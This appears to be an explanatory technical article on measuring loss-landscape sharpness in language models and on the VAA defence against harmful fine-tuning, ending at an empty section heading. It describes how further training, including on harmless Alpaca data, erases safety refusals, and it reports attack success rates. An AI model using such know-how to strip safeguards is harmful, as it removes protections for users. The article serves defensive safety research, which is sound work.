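# Weight perturbation and loss-landscape sharpness as measures of robustness in fine-tuned language models

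## How weights are perturbed and sharpness is measured

Weight perturbation tests a trained neural network by making small changes to its weights, the numbers set during training, and measuring how much worse the network then performs. The changes are either random or chosen to do damage. The loss landscape is flat around a network whose performance hardly changes and sharp around one whose performance collapses. For most of the method's history, researchers used it to study why some image classifiers do better than others on images outside their training set. More recently, researchers have proposed using sharpness to predict, with little compute, which of a language model's trained behaviours are easy to undo. Such predictions would be useful because developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests late in training, and further training can remove those refusals.

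### Parameters, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. A model's $n$ weights can be written as one list, a vector $w$, so every possible setting of the weights is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Most of the language models in this literature have about 8 billion weights or fewer.

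The loss is a single number for how badly the model does on a set of examples $G$:

$$L_G(w)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\ell(w;x)$$

Here $\ell(w;x)$ is the loss on one example. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. The subscript $G$ denotes a data group, which is a subset of examples chosen to be measured separately. The same weights have one loss on cooking recipes and another on safety examples, so each group has its own loss landscape.

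The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and points in the direction of steepest rise. To lower the loss, the training program moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. At a local minimum, the gradient is zero and no nearby point has a lower loss.

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions with good answers or dangerous requests with refusals. Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests. It may be deliberate, as when someone trains the model on dangerous questions with full answers, or a side effect of training on material that contains nothing dangerous. In either case, the weights move from $w$ to $w+\delta$ and the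 loss on the safety examples changes with them, which is why small artificial changes $\delta$ might be informative.

The idea of flat minima began with *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994), which proposed an algorithm that searches for large connected regions of weights where the error stays about constant. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explained that many weights in such a region need only low precision, so the network takes fewer bits to describe, and that simple networks should do better on new data. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) used sharpness to explain why networks that learn from large batches of examples at each step do worse on new data than networks that learn from small ones. The largest loss within a small box around the trained weights was far higher after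 large-batch training. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) turned this measurement into a training method, SAM, which cut one image classifier's error on the CIFAR-10 benchmark from 2.2 to 1.6 percent. All of this work concerned performance on new data. Even for that purpose, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* objected early on that most notions of flatness are unreliable for deep networks because of symmetries in how their weights can be scaled.

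### Drawing a slice of the landscape

Nobody can plot a function of eight billion variables, so researchers plot it along a line or across a plane. For a line they pick a direction $d$, a vector with one entry per weight, and draw

$$f(\alpha)=L(w+\alpha d)$$

The trained model is at $\alpha=0$. Every other point on the curve is the loss of a slightly different model on the same examples, so a plot with fifty points takes fifty evaluations. Adding a second direction $e$ turns the plot into a surface, $f(\alpha,\beta)=L(w+\alpha d+\beta e)$, which takes correspondingly more evaluations. One can also plot the loss along the line between two trained models $w$ and $w'$, where the weights are $(1-\alpha)w+\alpha w'$.

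The length of a random direction $d$ matters because a shift of one unit barely affects a network with large weights but ruins one with tiny weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, therefore divide $d$ into blocks, one for the weights that feed each neuron or filter, and rescale each block to the length of the corresponding block of $w$.

Li and colleagues point out that the curvature in a random slice is a weighted average of the curvatures in all directions of the full space. Negative curvature in a plot of the slice is therefore evidence of negative curvature in the full landscape, but a plot that looks like a smooth bowl does not rule out a few very steep directions. A random slice will almost always be nearly perpendicular to any particular steep direction, because the typical cosine of the angle between two random vectors in $n$ dimensions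 is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.0008 for a million weights and 0.000009 for eight billion.

### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

To get a number instead of a picture, researchers fix a radius $\rho$ and compute how much the loss rises at that distance from the trained weights. Average-case sharpness is the mean rise over random directions:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim N(0,I)}\left[L\left(w+\rho\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\right]-L(w)$$

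One draws a vector $g$ of independent normal random numbers, rescales it to length $\rho$, adds it to the weights, computes the loss, and averages over many draws. Worst-case sharpness replaces the average with a maximum over every change that fits inside the radius:

$$S_{\max}(w)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}L(w+\delta)-L(w)$$

The worst-case increase in loss is never negative, because the permitted changes include $\delta=0$, but the average increase can be negative if the weights are not at a minimum or if the loss curves downward in enough directions.

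The formula for the average follows *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022). *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) uses a different convention, in which $\rho$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight (in the adaptive version, relative to that weight's size). Without the adaptive scaling, the whole change has a typical length of $\rho\sqrt{n}$. With a million weights, that is a thousand times longer than under the other convention, so a reported radius is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

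Worst-case sharpness also depends on the number of examples in each batch. Andriushchenko and colleagues split 2,048 training examples into eight batches, searched for the weight change that raised the loss most on each batch, and averaged the eight results. The average of the eight maxima is at least as large as the maximum for a single weight change shared by all the batches, so smaller batches tend to give larger values for the same model.

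### What the two measures pick up

For small changes, a Taylor expansion shows which features of the landscape each measure depends on. To second order,

$$L(w+\delta)\approx L(w)+\nabla L(w)^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the $n\times n$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The gradient term is the slope along $\delta$ and the Hessian term is the bend. The Hessian has $n$ mutually perpendicular special directions, its eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ for each, which is the curvature in that direction.

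At a minimum the gradient term vanishes. If $a_i$ is the part of $\delta$ that lies along the $i$-th eigenvector, the rise in loss is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i a_i^2,\qquad \sum_i a_i^2=\|\delta\|^2\le\rho^2$$

An adversary who wants to make this sum as large as possible should spend the whole length on the direction with the largest eigenvalue, which gives

$$S_{\max}\approx\frac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}(H)$$

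A random change spreads its length evenly. Each $a_i^2$ is on average $\rho^2/n$, so

$$S_{\text{avg}}\approx\frac{\rho^2}{2n}\sum_i\lambda_i=\frac{\rho^2}{2n}\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}(H)$, is the sum of all the eigenvalues. (With noise of standard deviation $\rho$ on every weight, the $n$ in the denominator disappears.) Worst-case sharpness at a minimum is a statement about one direction; average-case sharpness is a statement about the mean of all of them. The first of these formulas also works backwards. Zhuang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training*, show that at a minimum, for a small radius, one can recover the largest eigenvalue from the worst-case rise as $2S_{\max}/\rho^2$.

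Away from a minimum, the gradient affects the worst-case measure but not the average. It cancels out of the average because a random direction and its opposite are equally likely and have opposite slopes. The worst case includes it because the loss rises fastest along the gradient, where a step of length $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\rho\|\nabla L(w)\|$. This term shrinks in proportion to the radius, while the curvature term shrinks with its square, so the gradient term is larger when the radius is small enough. For example, with a gradient of length 1, a largest eigenvalue of 10 and a radius of 0.01, the gradient contributes 0.01 and the curvature at most 0.0005.

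A fine-tuned language model may be close to a minimum on the data it has just learned from and still be on a steep slope for another group of data. Worst-case sharpness on that group then mostly measures the slope and depends little on curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues guarded against this in their small-scale experiments by keeping only models with at most 1 percent training error, where curvature is more likely to dominate.

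### A worked example

A hypothetical model has a million weights and is exactly at a minimum of its loss. One eigenvalue of its Hessian is 1,000, and the other 999,999 are each 0.001. The perturbation radius is 0.1.

In the worst direction, the loss rises by $\tfrac12\times0.1^2\times1000=5$, which would make a language model unusable. The trace is about $1000+1000=2000$, so a random change of the same length raises the loss by $\tfrac12\times0.1^2\times2000/1{,}000{,}000=0.00001$. The two measurements differ by a factor of 500,000 for the same model and radius.

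If the one large eigenvalue is replaced with another 0.001, the worst-case rise drops from 5 to 0.000005, a factor of a million, while the average-case rise only halves. Tests that use only random noise would therefore show a modest difference between a model that is extremely sensitive in one direction and a model with no such direction.

The noise convention can reverse the comparison between average and worst-case rises in loss. If each weight receives noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average rise is 10, which is higher than the worst-case rise for a perturbation of total length 0.1. The two figures aren't comparable, because the noise has a total length of about 100. At that length, the quadratic formula would give a worst-case rise of five million, although the formula would no longer hold.

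Real Hessians are less extreme than this, but Keskar and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They searched for the largest loss near the weights, both in all directions and within random 100-dimensional subspaces. For a deep convolutional network after large-batch training, the loss rose by about 925 on their percentage scale in the full search and by about 25 in the random subspaces. They describe the loss as rising steeply only along a small subspace, about 5 percent of the whole, and as relatively flat in most other directions.

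### Searching for the worst direction

Average-case sharpness is easy to estimate: draw noise, compute the loss, repeat. Worst-case sharpness requires a search, and two procedures are common.

The cheaper one is the step inside SAM. It starts from the observation that, for a small radius, the loss is nearly linear, and the worst direction of a linear function is its gradient. One computes $\nabla L(w)$, rescales it to length $\rho$, and adds it to the weights:

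$$\hat\delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}$$

The sharpness estimate is the loss at $w+\hat\delta$ minus the loss at $w$. When used for training, SAM computes a second gradient at $w+\hat\delta$ and uses it to take an ordinary downhill step from $w$, $w\leftarrow w-\eta\nabla L(w+\hat\delta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one. Foret and colleagues recommend $\rho=0.05$ as a default. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, they found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 1 after training with SAM and about 24 after training without it.

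A single gradient step is an unreliable measure of sharpness close to a minimum, where the gradient is tiny and its direction depends on exactly where the weights stopped. Suppose the model in the worked example has stopped one unit away from its minimum along one of the flat directions. The gradient there has length 0.001 and points along that flat direction. A normalized step of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by only about 0.0001, while a step of the same size along the sharpest direction would raise it by 5. Wen and colleagues prove that, among solutions with equally low loss, penalizing the rise along the gradient favours those whose smallest nonzero eigenvalue is lowest, whereas penalizing the true worst case favours those whose top eigenvalue is lowest. They also prove that SAM with full batches does reduce the worst case, because the gradient gradually lines up with the top eigenvector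 during training. That alignment comes from SAM's update rule and need not occur in a model trained in the ordinary way, so a single gradient step may miss that model's sharpest direction.

Projected gradient ascent is the more thorough search. It begins with some change $\delta_0$ inside the radius, often a random one, and then repeats one operation:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_\rho\big(\delta_k+\eta\,\nabla L(w+\delta_k)\big)$$

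Each step computes the gradient at the already perturbed weights and moves them a short distance uphill. If the total change is then longer than $\rho$, the projection $\Pi_\rho$ shrinks it back to length $\rho$. The final measurement is the highest loss found during the search. In the worked example, a random start is enough for the search to find the sharp direction. A random change of length 0.1 has a component of about 0.0001 along that direction, so the slope there is $1000\times0.0001=0.1$, a hundred times steeper than in any of the flat directions. The next step is therefore almost entirely along the sharp direction.

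Results depend on the step size $\eta$, so Andriushchenko and colleagues use Auto-PGD, a variant first designed to find small input changes that fool a network. Auto-PGD halves the step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. They report that 20 steps are typically enough for the sharpness value to settle.

Both procedures yield only a lower bound on worst-case sharpness. The true value is the maximum over every point within the radius, but each procedure evaluates the loss at only one point or a few dozen, so it may miss much higher losses. Even a search that has converged may have found only a local maximum. Keskar and colleagues acknowledged that their maximization was inexact, because evaluating the loss took so much computation that they were limited to ten iterations. A large measured value therefore proves that a damaging change exists nearby, while a small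 one may come from a flat landscape or a poor search. When one data group looks sharper than another, it is worth checking that the search worked equally well on both.

### Curvature in models with billions of weights

The Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace also measure sharpness, without a search. For 8 billion weights, the Hessian $H$ has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, too many to compute its eigenvalues directly, but software can multiply it by a vector without constructing the full matrix. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) describes how to get both quantities from such products. Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $H$ and rescaling it until it settles on the direction of greatest curvature. Averaging $v^{\top}Hv$ over vectors $v$ whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$ estimates the trace. The products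 require differentiating twice, which the fastest implementations of a language model's attention layers do not support, so the measurement must use slower code.

These computational demands have kept most direct studies small, at around 10 million parameters according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a substitute that takes less compute and is based on the link between curvature and unstable training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) instead estimates sharpness in billion-parameter models from weight perturbations. Its estimate closely tracked the true largest eigenvalue throughout the pretraining of Pythia-14m, a model with 14 million weights. This result is reassuring, but the check had to use a model hundreds of times smaller than the ones of interest. *How Far Can Sharpness and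 Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) approximates the Hessian quantities using perturbations of finite size. For the trace, it averages the loss rise over random noise and divides by the squared noise scale. For the top eigenvalue, it refines several trial directions by gradient ascent and keeps the largest value.

Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, applied both sharpness formulas to XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, during fine-tuning. They drew only 15 noise samples for each measurement because of the compute required. In the worked example above, 15 samples would leave a standard error of about 18 percent on the random average, mostly because the samples vary in how much of their noise lies along the one sharp direction.

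### Four meanings of robustness

People who measure sharpness often call the result robustness, a word that covers at least four properties. A model can have some without the others.

Average-case sharpness directly measures how well a model tolerates random noise in its weights, at the noise level used in the test. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noted in 1997 that one of their flatness conditions amounts to a "robustness condition" of this kind.

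Tolerance of further training concerns a change $\delta$ that is neither random nor the worst possible. It is the sum of many gradient steps on new data. Write $F$ for the new data and $G$ for the group whose loss one cares about, such as the safety examples. One small step of size $\eta$ on $F$ changes the loss on $G$ by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_G^{\top}\nabla L_F+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla L_F^{\top}H_G\nabla L_F$$

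The first term depends on the angle between the two gradients. Training on $F$ also improves $G$ if they point the same way, and harms it if they oppose each other. At an exact minimum of $L_G$, only the second term remains, which is the curvature of $G$ along the direction in which $F$ pushes the weights. Neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue of $H_G$ determines this curvature. A group can be very sharp in a direction that no realistic training data pushes toward, or only mildly curved overall but still curved in the direction of the next fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning may also move the weights much further than the radius of the test.

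Tolerance of compression is another measure of robustness. Quantization, the usual way to make a language model smaller, stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest value on a coarse grid. The rounding errors are spread over all the weights, as random noise is, but the weights themselves determine the errors. Rounding a million weights to the nearest 0.001 moves the model a distance of about 0.29 in weight space, nearly three times the radius in the worked example. Pruning is more selective because it sets only the smallest weights to zero.

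Knowing the true worst-case sharpness at a large enough radius would answer all three of these questions, since a maximum over all changes includes the ones that noise, training and rounding produce. A low value would guarantee that none of these changes raises the loss by much, but the lower bounds that researchers can compute do not give this guarantee.

Tests of tolerance to changed inputs keep the weights at $w$ and use examples that differ from those in training. Liu and Gurevych study image classifiers on pictures with added noise or from another domain, such as sketches, and language models that learn a task in English and are tested on it in other languages. The usual argument for a link to sharpness, which Andriushchenko and colleagues set out before testing it, is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, and a point in the middle of a wide valley will still have a low loss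 after a small shift. This assumes that the new data only shift the valley slightly, but they may equally well change the shape of the surface.

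## Safety examples that fine-tuning erases and those it leaves intact

When further training removes some of a model's refusals, others usually remain. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, concluded that models lose the same safety examples each time, and that the loss landscape is sharper for those examples than for the rest. They designed a training method, VAA, to protect the examples at risk.

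VAA is designed for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. The company first trains the model on safety examples, each pairing a dangerous request with a safe answer. A customer then uploads a dataset, and the company fine-tunes the model on it. A share $p$ of the dataset may be harmful, meaning dangerous requests with full answers. Because the company doesn't know in advance what customers will upload, VAA changes only the safety training.

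### Counting forgotten examples

To find out which safety examples are at risk, Chen and colleagues fine-tune a safety-trained model and stop at intervals to put the original dangerous requests to it again. Write $h_i^t=1$ if the answer to request $i$ at check $t$ is harmful and $h_i^t=0$ if it is safe, with $t=0$ for the check before fine-tuning. The forgetting count is

$$\text{ForgotNum}_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\left(h_i^t>h_i^0\right)$$

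where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An example with a count above zero is vulnerable, and one with a count of zero is invulnerable.

The count can rise only for requests that the model answered safely before fine-tuning. A request that the model never learned to answer safely therefore keeps a count of zero and is placed in the invulnerable group, along with the requests whose safe answers best survive fine-tuning.

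An example is classed as vulnerable if it produces a harmful answer at any check, so the split is sensitive to errors in judging the answers. Suppose the judge is a moderation model that wrongly flags 2 percent of safe answers, independently at each check. After ten checks, about 18 percent of stable examples would be wrongly classed as vulnerable. Chen and colleagues do not state how many checks they made. They suggest that future work replace the two groups with a continuous scale of vulnerability, which would reduce the effect of a single wrong judgement.

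Since the company cannot see future uploads, VAA splits the safety examples using a trial run. The trial data are Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, plus 10 percent harmful examples that do not appear in the later tests. Alpaca can weaken safety training even without the harmful examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model complied with none of the harmful requests in a test set after safety training. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate to 66.96 percent, and fine-tuning on 5,000 raised it to 67.88 percent. One would expect such a plateau if some refusals were much harder to remove than others, but the two rates do not show whether the model refused the same requests both times.

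### Do the forgotten sets overlap more than chance?

A trial run on Alpaca is useful only if fine-tuning on other data erases the same safety examples. Chen and colleagues tested this with two comparisons. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on SST-2, where the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, with 0, 10 or 20 percent harmful data in the mix. In the second, they kept the harmful share at 10 percent and varied the task between SST-2, AG News (sorting news articles) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), with different harmful examples for each.

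Fine-tuning with 10 or 20 percent harmful data erased about twice as many safety examples as fine-tuning with none. For the overlap, Chen and colleagues define two quantities. Suppose that, out of $N$ safety examples, the model forgets $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ in the three settings, and that $c$ of them are the same examples every time. Then

$$\text{CommonForgot}=\frac{c}{N},\qquad \text{CommonForgotRatio}=\frac{c}{\min(k_1,k_2,k_3)}$$

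The ratio is 1 when every example in the smallest set also appears in the other two. Chen and colleagues show the overlaps as shaded parts of a bar chart. In the text, they call the ratio across harmful-data rates high and the overlap across tasks substantial, but they give no number for either and don't compare them to chance.

If each setting erased examples at random and independently, with forgetting rates $a_1\le a_2\le a_3$, the expected share forgotten in all three would be $a_1a_2a_3$. Dividing by the smallest rate gives an expected ratio of about $a_2a_3$, so the chance level depends only on the two larger rates. It is 4 percent for rates of 10, 20 and 20 percent, but 64 percent for rates of 40, 80 and 80 percent, so a ratio of 64 percent at those higher rates would not be evidence that the settings tend to erase the same examples.

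The true rates were probably nearer the low end. Chen and colleagues mention that the invulnerable group is much larger than the vulnerable one, so the Alpaca trial erased fewer than half of the safety examples. If the same was true in each of the other settings, the ratio expected by chance would be below 25 percent, and an overlap that could fairly be called "high" would be well above that.

An overlap above chance shows that the vulnerable examples differ from the rest in some persistent way, but the difference could have many causes. Some requests may be borderline, so that a small change in the wording of the answer changes the moderation model's verdict. The pretrained model may have been more likely to answer some requests from the start. Or a particular round of safety training may have happened to leave some examples half-learned, in which case every fine-tuning run that starts from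 the resulting model would erase them. Repeating the safety training with a different random seed and counting again would separate this last possibility from the others, but the paper does not include this test.

A larger design could also show how much forgetting depends on the example and how much on the new task. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Forgetting in Language Model Fine-Tuning with Statistical Analysis of Example Associations*, recorded how much a model forgets each of $N$ earlier examples while learning each of $M$ new tasks, and arranged the results in an $M\times N$ matrix. An example that is fragile in general has high values for every task in such a matrix, whereas one that is forgotten only after training on one kind of data has a single high value. Three settings at a time are too few to distinguish these cases reliably.

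### Two landscapes of one model

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between the groups by sharpness. Their evidence is a figure for a safety-trained model before any harmful fine-tuning, which plots the loss on vulnerable and invulnerable examples separately as the weights change. They conclude that vulnerable examples often show "greater sensitivity to changes in model weights", and that this helps explain why fine-tuning, which always changes the weights, erases them.

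The paper does not state the direction or size of the weight changes, or whether the plot rescales them to the size of the weights. Anyone repeating the measurement would have to look for these settings in the code that Chen and colleagues released. They matter a great deal because a random direction would make the figure show average-case sharpness, while a gradient direction would bring it closer to the worst case. The paper also gives no sharpness value for either group.

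Even if the settings were known, the figure would compare only two groups in one model, so it could not show whether the model forgets the sharper examples within each group more often. Chen and colleagues also grouped the examples by whether the model had forgotten them, and only then examined the landscapes. A test of whether sharpness predicts forgetting would instead measure each example's sharpness before fine-tuning, rank the examples, and check whether the model forgets the sharpest ones first.

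The forgetting count depends on whether the model's own answer is harmful, while the landscape figure presumably shows the training loss, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the safe answer in the dataset. A model that switches from one polite refusal to another may therefore have a much higher loss on the dataset's answer and still be safe.

Chen and colleagues give two accounts of the vulnerable examples that are hard to reconcile. They describe these examples as "successfully learned during the alignment phase", but they also suggest that the phenomenon arises because some subsets are "insufficiently learned". If the second account is right, the vulnerable group probably starts from a higher loss, which can make a group look sharper even when what the model learned from it is just as robust. The two groups' starting losses would help to decide between the accounts, but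 the paper's text does not include them.

### The group objective

VAA tries to make the model learn both groups equally well, and to make both tolerant of weight changes. For group $i$, with loss $L_i$, the quantity to minimize is the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the sharpness:

$$f_i(w)=L_i(w)+\lambda\big(L_i(w+\delta_i)-L_i(w)\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ stands for the most damaging weight change for that group within a set radius. Collecting the terms in $L_i(w)$ gives

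$$f_i(w)=(1-\lambda)L_i(w)+\lambda L_i(w+\delta_i)$$

The objective is the ordinary training loss at $\lambda=0$ and only the loss at the perturbed weights at $\lambda=1$, as in SAM. A group with a loss of 0.5 and a perturbed loss of 0.9 has an objective of 0.6 at $\lambda=0.25$. VAA raises $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1 so that the model first learns to give safe answers and then to keep giving them when its weights change.

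VAA does not search for the true worst change. It uses SAM's single gradient step, computed on examples from one group, so both groups get a push of the same length $\rho$, each in its own steepest direction. To first order, this gives

$$f_i(w)\approx L_i(w)+\lambda\rho\,\|\nabla L_i(w)\|$$

Slope affects this objective more than curvature does at a small radius. A group that the model has not finished learning has high loss and a steep slope, so it will usually score badly whatever its curvature.

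The perturbation is meant to simulate the weight change that a customer's fine-tuning will cause, but the two may differ greatly in size. The experiments use the AdamW optimizer, and unless training starts with a warm-up period, its first update moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate. With 7 billion weights and the learning rate of 0.00003 used for harmful fine-tuning, that update has a length of about 2.5, while SAM's recommended perturbation radius, $\rho$, is 0.05. A run of 1,000 examples has about 625 updates. Chen and colleagues do not include a value for $\rho$ in their list of training settings.

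The perturbation may also differ in direction from the change that fine-tuning makes. It follows the gradient of the loss on safe answers, while fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on the customer's data. In their ACL 2026 paper on the *OASIS* defence, Tang, Peng and colleagues argue that the directions used in existing perturbation defences often conflict with the gradients of harmful data and can help the model learn harmful content.

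In practice VAA seems to apply $\lambda$ as a probability. Chen and colleagues describe raising the chance of a perturbation from 0 to 100 percent during training. Only the perturbed steps need a second gradient computation, so if the chance rises steadily, VAA averages 1.5 gradient computations per step. This matches the overhead they report. Vaccine and Booster, two of the rival defences they tested, need about 2 and 3 per step.

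### The sampler

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. If a fifth of the safety examples are vulnerable, they contribute a fifth of the average, and the model can do well overall while doing badly on them. VAA replaces the average with group DRO, a method that researchers had earlier used for classifiers that fail on rare groups:

$$\min_w\ \max_{q}\ \sum_i q_i f_i(w),\qquad q_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i q_i=1$$

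A sampler picks group $i$ with probability $q_i$. For fixed weights, maximizing over the $q_i$ puts all the probability on the group with the higher objective, so training has to improve the model on whichever group is currently worse.

Jumping all the way to the worse group at every step would make training unstable. The sampler therefore moves gradually. It maximizes the expected objective minus a penalty for straying from its previous probabilities:

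$$\eta_q\sum_i q_i f_i-\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{q_i^{\text{old}}}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero, with a multiplier to keep the sum at 1, gives

$$q_i=\frac{q_i^{\text{old}}\,e^{\eta_q f_i}}{\sum_j q_j^{\text{old}}\,e^{\eta_q f_j}}$$

(Two intermediate lines of the derivation in the paper have a wrong sign, but the final update there is the same as this one.)

Each training step draws examples from only one group, so only that group's objective is available for the update. The update replaces $f_i$ with $f_i/q_i$ for the group drawn and with zero for the other. A group drawn with probability $q_i$ thus contributes $q_i\times f_i/q_i=f_i$ on average. Suppose both probabilities are 0.5, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the objectives are 2 for the vulnerable group and 1 for the invulnerable group. The vulnerable group's probability rises to 0.60 if that group is drawn and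 falls to 0.45 if the other is. The average of the two outcomes is 0.524, almost the same as the 0.525 from the exact update, which uses both objectives. Over many steps, the vulnerable group's probability tends to rise as long as its objective stays higher.

Chen and colleagues write that the best solution has equal objectives for all groups, and that the sampler would ideally end up choosing between them evenly, but neither is guaranteed. If the safe answers in one group are harder to predict, perhaps because their wording varies more, that group's loss can stay higher however long the model trains. The sampler would then end up drawing almost entirely from that group. If the objectives do become equal, the probabilities stop changing at whatever values they have reached, which may not be one half each.

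### What the training achieved

The tests used Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, each with 7 billion weights. Each model trained for five epochs (passes through the data) on 2,000 safety examples, then for five more on a customer's task with 10 percent harmful data. Both stages could change all the weights. The moderation model then scored the answers to dangerous requests that were not in the training data.

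When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film reviews, its harmful score was 32.87 percent after ordinary safety training and 20.00 percent after VAA. Accuracy on the reviews was 91 percent in both cases. VAA also lowered the score from 33.07 to 21.12 on AG News, from 41.63 to 31.08 on GSM8K, and from 30.48 to 27.09 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Its average over the four tasks was 24.82, against 34.51 for ordinary training. Of the three rival defences, Vaccine, which perturbs the model's internal representations during safety training, had the best average, 31.28. RepNoise, which makes information about harmful content harder to recover, averaged 32.92. Booster, which limits how quickly the model can learn from harmful examples, averaged 34.76, slightly worse than no defence. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists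 all three rivals as methods for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so they may have been at a disadvantage when every weight could change.

VAA also helped when the customer's SST-2 data contained no harmful examples. The score was 12.35 after VAA and 23.11 after ordinary training. When 20 percent of the data was harmful, the scores were 25.30 and 38.84, respectively.

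Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. The size of the test allows an estimate of some of the uncertainty. They report testing 1,000 requests, but 32.87 percent is not a possible share of 1,000 answers. It is 165 out of 502, and all but one of the other 19 scores in the main comparison also fit 502 (the exception is VAA's 20.00). With about 500 answers, a score between 20 and 30 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly 3. The drop of almost 13 points on SST-2 is far larger than that, but the drop of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval is only slightly larger. These estimates cover only the choice of test requests, and a second training run with a different seed could add more variation.

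A lower harmful score after fine-tuning could mean that the model lost less of its safety training or that it was safer to begin with. The result tables contain no scores from before fine-tuning, but the changes between epochs offer some evidence. After one epoch of harmful fine-tuning on SST-2, Llama 2 scored 14.60 with VAA and 27.69 with ordinary training. Both scores rose by a little over 5 points during the next four epochs, so VAA's benefit arose before or during the first epoch. Qwen2.5 showed some sign of slower erosion with VAA, as its score rose by 4.4 points between the first and fifth epochs, compared with 6.2 after ordinary training.

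### Does the grouping matter?

Chen and colleagues also trained variants of VAA on SST-2, to see which parts of the method were responsible for the improvement.

| Safety training | Harmful score after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| VAA | 20.00 |
| VAA with 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.08 |
| VAA without groups | 26.42 |
| Fixed sampling, in inverse proportion to group size | 28.64 |
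| Vulnerable group only | 29.26 |
| Ordinary safety training | 32.87 |
| Invulnerable group only | 33.98 |

The description of the variant without groups implies that it still perturbs the weights. If so, perturbation accounts for about half of the improvement, and the groups and the sampler together account for the other half. The groups contribute 6.4 points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so their effect is probably real, but repeating the experiment would help confirm it.

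The fixed-sampling result does not fit well with the idea that the vulnerable examples merely need more practice. Fixed sampling samples the smaller, vulnerable group more heavily than ordinary training does, yet it scored 2 points worse than using no groups at all. That gap is within the noise, but it shows no sign of a benefit. Adjusting the balance between groups during training in response to the losses seems to be what helped.

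Training on the vulnerable group alone gave a score 4.7 points better than training on the invulnerable group alone, even though it used fewer distinct examples. This is the best evidence in the paper that the vulnerable examples are more informative. The lay summary of *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* goes further and calls them often the most important ones for teaching safe behaviour. However, the difference between the groups is about one and a half standard errors, and leaving out the invulnerable group still made the score 9 points worse than VAA's.

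A control with random groups is missing. It would divide the safety examples at random into groups of the same sizes and run the same sampler. The forgetting counts would be unnecessary if the harmful score stayed near 20, but would explain the lower score if it rose to about 26. Swapping 10 percent of the labels changes too little to settle this, and removing the groups also removes the sampler. Grouping the examples by loss at the end of ordinary safety training would be another useful comparison, because it would require no trial fine-tuning.

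For Qwen2.5, Chen and colleagues reused the groups of examples they had found with Llama 2. After five epochs of harmful fine-tuning, the harmful score was 22.11 with VAA, 33.07 with ordinary training and 29.48 with Vaccine, the best of the other methods. They take this as strong evidence that the same examples are vulnerable in different models. But they did not check which examples Qwen2.5 itself forgets, and they did not test VAA's perturbation on it without the groups. The perturbation alone may have produced much of the gain, as it apparently did for Llama 2.

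The training results also do not test whether sharpness is the explanation. The paper reports neither loss landscapes nor forgetting counts after VAA, so it is unknown whether the vulnerable group's landscape became flatter or whether the examples that the method singles out now survive fine-tuning. The harmful scores were measured on new requests and show only that the model as a whole became safer.

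### Other data and stronger attacks

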